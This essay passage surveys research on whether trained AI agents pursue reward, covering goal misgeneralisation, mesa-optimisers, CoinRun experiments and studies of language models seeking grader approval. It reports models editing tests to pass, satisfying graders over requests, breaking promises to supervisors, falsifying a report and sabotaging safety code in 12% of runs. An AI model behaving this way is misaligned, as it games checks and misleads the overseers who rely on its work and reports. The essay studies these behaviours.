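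The most active dispute is about completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a walk and a breakfast, and still has none when the walk comes with a dollar. It may trade the walk with a dollar for the breakfast, then trade the breakfast for the plain walk, losing a dollar. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley answered that such an agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the walk with a dollar, it would refuse the plain walk and keep the breakfast. An agent that follows this rule never ends up with something worse than it could have had, even though it has no utility function.

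The rule works, but the agent has to remember every option it has turned down. Critics also point out that each refusal commits it a little further. Once the agent has exchanged the walk and its dollar for the breakfast, it behaves as though the breakfast were at least as good. Over a long series of choices, it may act more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Whether it ever behaves exactly like one depends on the offers it gets, so the argument from exploitation doesn't show that every capable agent must have a utility function from the start.

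Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, for example one that assigns 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to all others. Even a robot that only twitches would maximise such a function, and nobody could money-pump it, because by that measure it never loses anything. The money pump argument applies only to an agent that cares about something specific, such as money or food, and prefers more of it. A hungry junco does, and an experimenter can check this by offering it more seeds. Before applying the argument to a machine, one has to find out whether it has such a preference.

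## Does a trained agent pursue the reward it was trained on?

Training with rewards makes rewarded behaviour more common, almost by definition. It is much less certain that the trained agent aims at reward, so that it would look for a new way to get reward if the old one stopped working. The obvious guess that the agent prefers more reward to less combines these two claims.

### Four things an agent might pursue

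Suppose designers train a robot to put rubbish in a bin. A camera above the bin gives the robot a point whenever something drops in, and all the rubbish in the training building happens to be drinks cans. After training, the robot fills the bin reliably. At least four descriptions fit it:

- **It pursues the designers' goal.** In a new building it picks up paper as well as cans, and it carries on when the camera is off.
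- **It pursues the reward.** If it discovers that waving a can in front of the camera also scores, it stands there and waves.
- **It pursues something that accompanied the reward.** It collects cans, so in a new building it takes full ones from people's desks and leaves the paper on the floor.
- **It pursues no single thing.** It has a set of habits, such as gripping shiny objects and turning towards the bin when its gripper is full. In a new building these habits may conflict, and no simple ranking of outcomes predicts what it will do.

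In the training building, all four robots behave alike and earn the same points. Someone has to change the building, the rubbish or the camera to tell them apart. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains skilful in a new situation but uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal, as the can collector does. This can happen even if the reward function specifies the task perfectly.

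### The argument from evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle because people designed it to be, but it doesn't pursue any goal. A network that labels images is usually similar. Training searched for settings that give few errors, but the finished network only turns a picture into a label.

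Training could also produce a network that itself searches through possible actions for ones that do well by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's standard match the one that training used.

Human evolution is the usual example of a mismatch between what is selected for and what the resulting agent pursues. Natural selection favoured traits that left our ancestors with more descendants. It produced skilful planners, but they plan for food, company and comfort, and many use contraception. Training similarly keeps changes to a network that raise its reward, and nobody specifies what goal the network should have. So training may also produce a skilful planner with some aim other than reward, and a high reward during training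 doesn't rule this out.

The argument from evolution requires only a standard by which some variants spread and others don't. Some critics object that evolution has no goal for people to depart from, but a process can apply such a standard without having a goal, as a sieve does. A more serious objection is that human evolution is a single case, which can show that a mismatch is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is in a different process.

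In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that evolution and AI training are very different processes. He is mainly disputing the prediction that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but his reasoning applies to goals too. Selection could change only genes, which set up a brain's reward signals and learning rules. Each animal then learned from an enormous number of experiences, and what it had learned was lost when it died. Training, by contrast, adjusts the learner itself, and each adjustment builds on the last.

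Pope thinks a developer could reproduce the human case only by building a second learner inside the system, giving it a reward that doesn't include human values, and letting it run without supervision and do billions of times more learning than the outer process.

He also denies that a taste for ice cream is a case of misgeneralisation, in which people learned to like fruit and then wrongly applied the lesson to ice cream. People ate ice cream, their brains' reward signals responded strongly, and they learned to want more. A machine in the same position would have received reward during training for the behaviour its designers later complained about.

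*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that animals pass on more than genes. They also teach their young and leave behind altered surroundings, such as beaver dams. This casts doubt on Pope's account of why human abilities grew so fast, but it does less to weaken the argument about goals, because a dam doesn't let selection change what a particular beaver has learned to want.

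One can also accept Pope's contrast and still expect mismatches. Training adjusts a network only according to what it does in training, so two aims that lead to the same actions there earn the same reward, and even very frequent adjustments favor neither. Newer language models also reason at length before answering, so they do some of their problem-solving within a single task. That brings them slightly closer to the learner inside a learner that Pope thought developers would have to build on purpose.

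### Does reward become the aim?

If training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, a learner might still come to want the reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that this generally doesn't happen. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would rather get the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward.

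Turner's argument rests on how reward enters the calculation. In policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the agent acts and the learning rule then makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward. Suppose the rubbish robot picks up a can that it sees with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)),

where *h* is a number stored in its network. Each time it picks one up, the rule changes *h* by

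step size × reward × (1 − *P*).

At *h* = 0, the probability is 50%. With a step size of 0.8 and a reward of 1, one success raises *h* to 0.4 and the probability to 60%, and a second success raises the probability to 67%. The robot doesn't need to know that it has received a point. The reward only determines how much the network changes, and the change leaves the robot with a stronger tendency to pick up cans. Turner therefore describes reward as a chisel that shapes the agent's thinking, and denies that it tells the agent which outcomes are good.

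He later limited the argument to methods of this kind, which learn a policy without learning a model of the world. This excludes important agents such as AlphaZero, which looks ahead for moves that lead to positions with a high estimated chance of winning, and AIXI, which explicitly calculates its expected reward. Critics expect the most capable AI systems to plan ahead too, as people do for important decisions.

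Policy-gradient methods can also produce agents that seek reward, through the same mechanism that Turner describes. Reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, and in a language model that can include a line of reasoning. If the model works out that the tests check only the format of an answer, and uses this to pass them, training strengthens that reasoning as well as the answer. So whether reward becomes an aim depends partly on how often the agent thinks about reward during training. The rubbish robot never thinks about reward because it has no concept of its own training, but a language model can, because it has read a great deal about how companies train language models.

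Language models sometimes think about their graders, the automated processes that score their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. A partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number and shown data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. It explicitly chose to satisfy the grader instead of the request.

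Cheating on tests is weaker evidence that a model pursues reward, because a model that copies the expected answers into its code may only have a habit of making tests pass. To apply Turner's pizza test, an experimenter has to separate the reward from the things that usually come with it.

### Running to where the coin used to be

Researchers first did this with simple game-playing agents. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward function matched the task. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided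 the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The more often Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place during training, the less often the agents missed it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over just the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agents to learn to reach coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn on levels where the coin had moved, although it received no information about reward there.

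The original agents had never seen the coin away from the wall, so they couldn't have learned which of the two earned the points. Their failure shows that an agent can earn high reward in training and still learn behaviour that misses the goal. It doesn't show that they were aiming for the wall, because an agent with a habit of moving right and avoiding danger would make the same runs. An experimenter could use William James's test to tell these explanations apart, by blocking the way to the right and leaving open a detour that starts to the left. An agent that took the detour would be aiming for the wall or something near it.

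### Models that learn to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early and report success. They then trained it on some of Anthropic's own training tasks, where such tricks earned reward. At about the time the model learned to use them, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

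When a line in the instructions used during training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

If the model had learned only to pursue reward, that line should have mattered less, because the same actions earned the same reward with or without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that the model associated forbidden cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that permission broke the association. If so, the model learned something more like a character than a single aim. Højmark and colleagues focus more on the grader, and interpret such results as models learning to treat its approval as a target separate from actually doing the task. They also cite a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place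 but hide it until certain cues appear.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured only the model's behaviour, not the belief or aim behind it. It also doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

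A model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, gave models false beliefs that put the grader in conflict with someone else. They then measured which one the models followed.

The researchers could not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might not believe it or might recognise the question as a test. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that answer.

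Instead, they trained the models further on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 for each preference. The documents described what someone rewards or prefers, and never how an AI model behaves, so the models could not simply imitate them. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks that had nothing to do with this and calculated

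gap = (rate of comprehensions if only the grader favours them) − (rate if only the users favour them).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The contrast is necessary because models infer one preference from another. In early trials without the contrast, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so it began using comprehensions.

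To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority in every case. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when users preferred the opposite style. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

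They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether its rival was users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these rivals instead, the gaps changed comparatively little over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any documents they read. The size of the increase varied, and on two of the four main sets of tasks the evidence for an increase was mixed.

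Coding style matters little to anyone, so the researchers ran a similar experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set a grader that rewarded finishing the task against a leadership that demanded honesty, or the other way round. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

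| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move, so the researchers usually report gaps in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

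The method also distinguishes reward-seeking from a narrow habit of cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A habit of editing tests would not by itself make a model write lists in whatever style it believes the grader rewards.

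This is better evidence about aims than cheating is, because the models changed their methods to fit a new belief about what the grader rewards. But the trend over training comes from one run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and further training on false documents may have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

The result also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might be protecting some other aim from being trained away. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would preserve about equally well, as natural selection preserves fit animals. It considers a hidden further aim less likely than these, because a model with such an aim needs an extra step of reasoning to see why it should earn reward at all. The experiment does not test this argument from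 simplicity.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with automatically checked rewards, but did not see reward-seeking grow. Olmo's training may not have increased reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either.

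### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

If o3 and Olmo do differ, the details of their training may explain why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate training pressures on a trait, much as Price's equation relates the spread of a gene to the fitness of its carriers. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

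For example, suppose a model practises on 10,000 tasks. If the tasks are split evenly into ten kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward up to 1,000 times, but if they are split evenly into 1,000 kinds, it can earn reward only up to ten times. A model that works out what the grader rewards can succeed on all 10,000 tasks in both cases.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less inclined a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before such reasoning takes over. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward can therefore come to dominate in the toy model if training is varied enough.

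Varied training solved the problem in CoinRun because moving the coin separated the reward from the wall, which had only happened to accompany it. But variety cannot separate the reward from the grader's verdict, because the verdict determines the reward. As training becomes more varied, fewer things accompany the reward by accident. The goals that still fit the training include the reward itself and, if the grader always judges correctly, the designers' goal.

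Grading errors favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks reward are equally skilful, and the grader rewards the wrong answer in 2% of tasks. The first earns an average reward of 0.98 per task and the second earns 1. The difference is small, but every wrongly graded task pushes training towards reward-seeking. With perfect grading, both models would earn 1, and the outcome would depend on which way of thinking came more easily to the model before training.

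The framework can predict how common a trait will become, but researchers still have to measure whether a particular model has it. They could train copies of the same model on equally varied tasks, changing only the share of tasks the grader scores incorrectly. They could then use contrasting documents to test whether the copies trained with more grading errors side with the grader more often.
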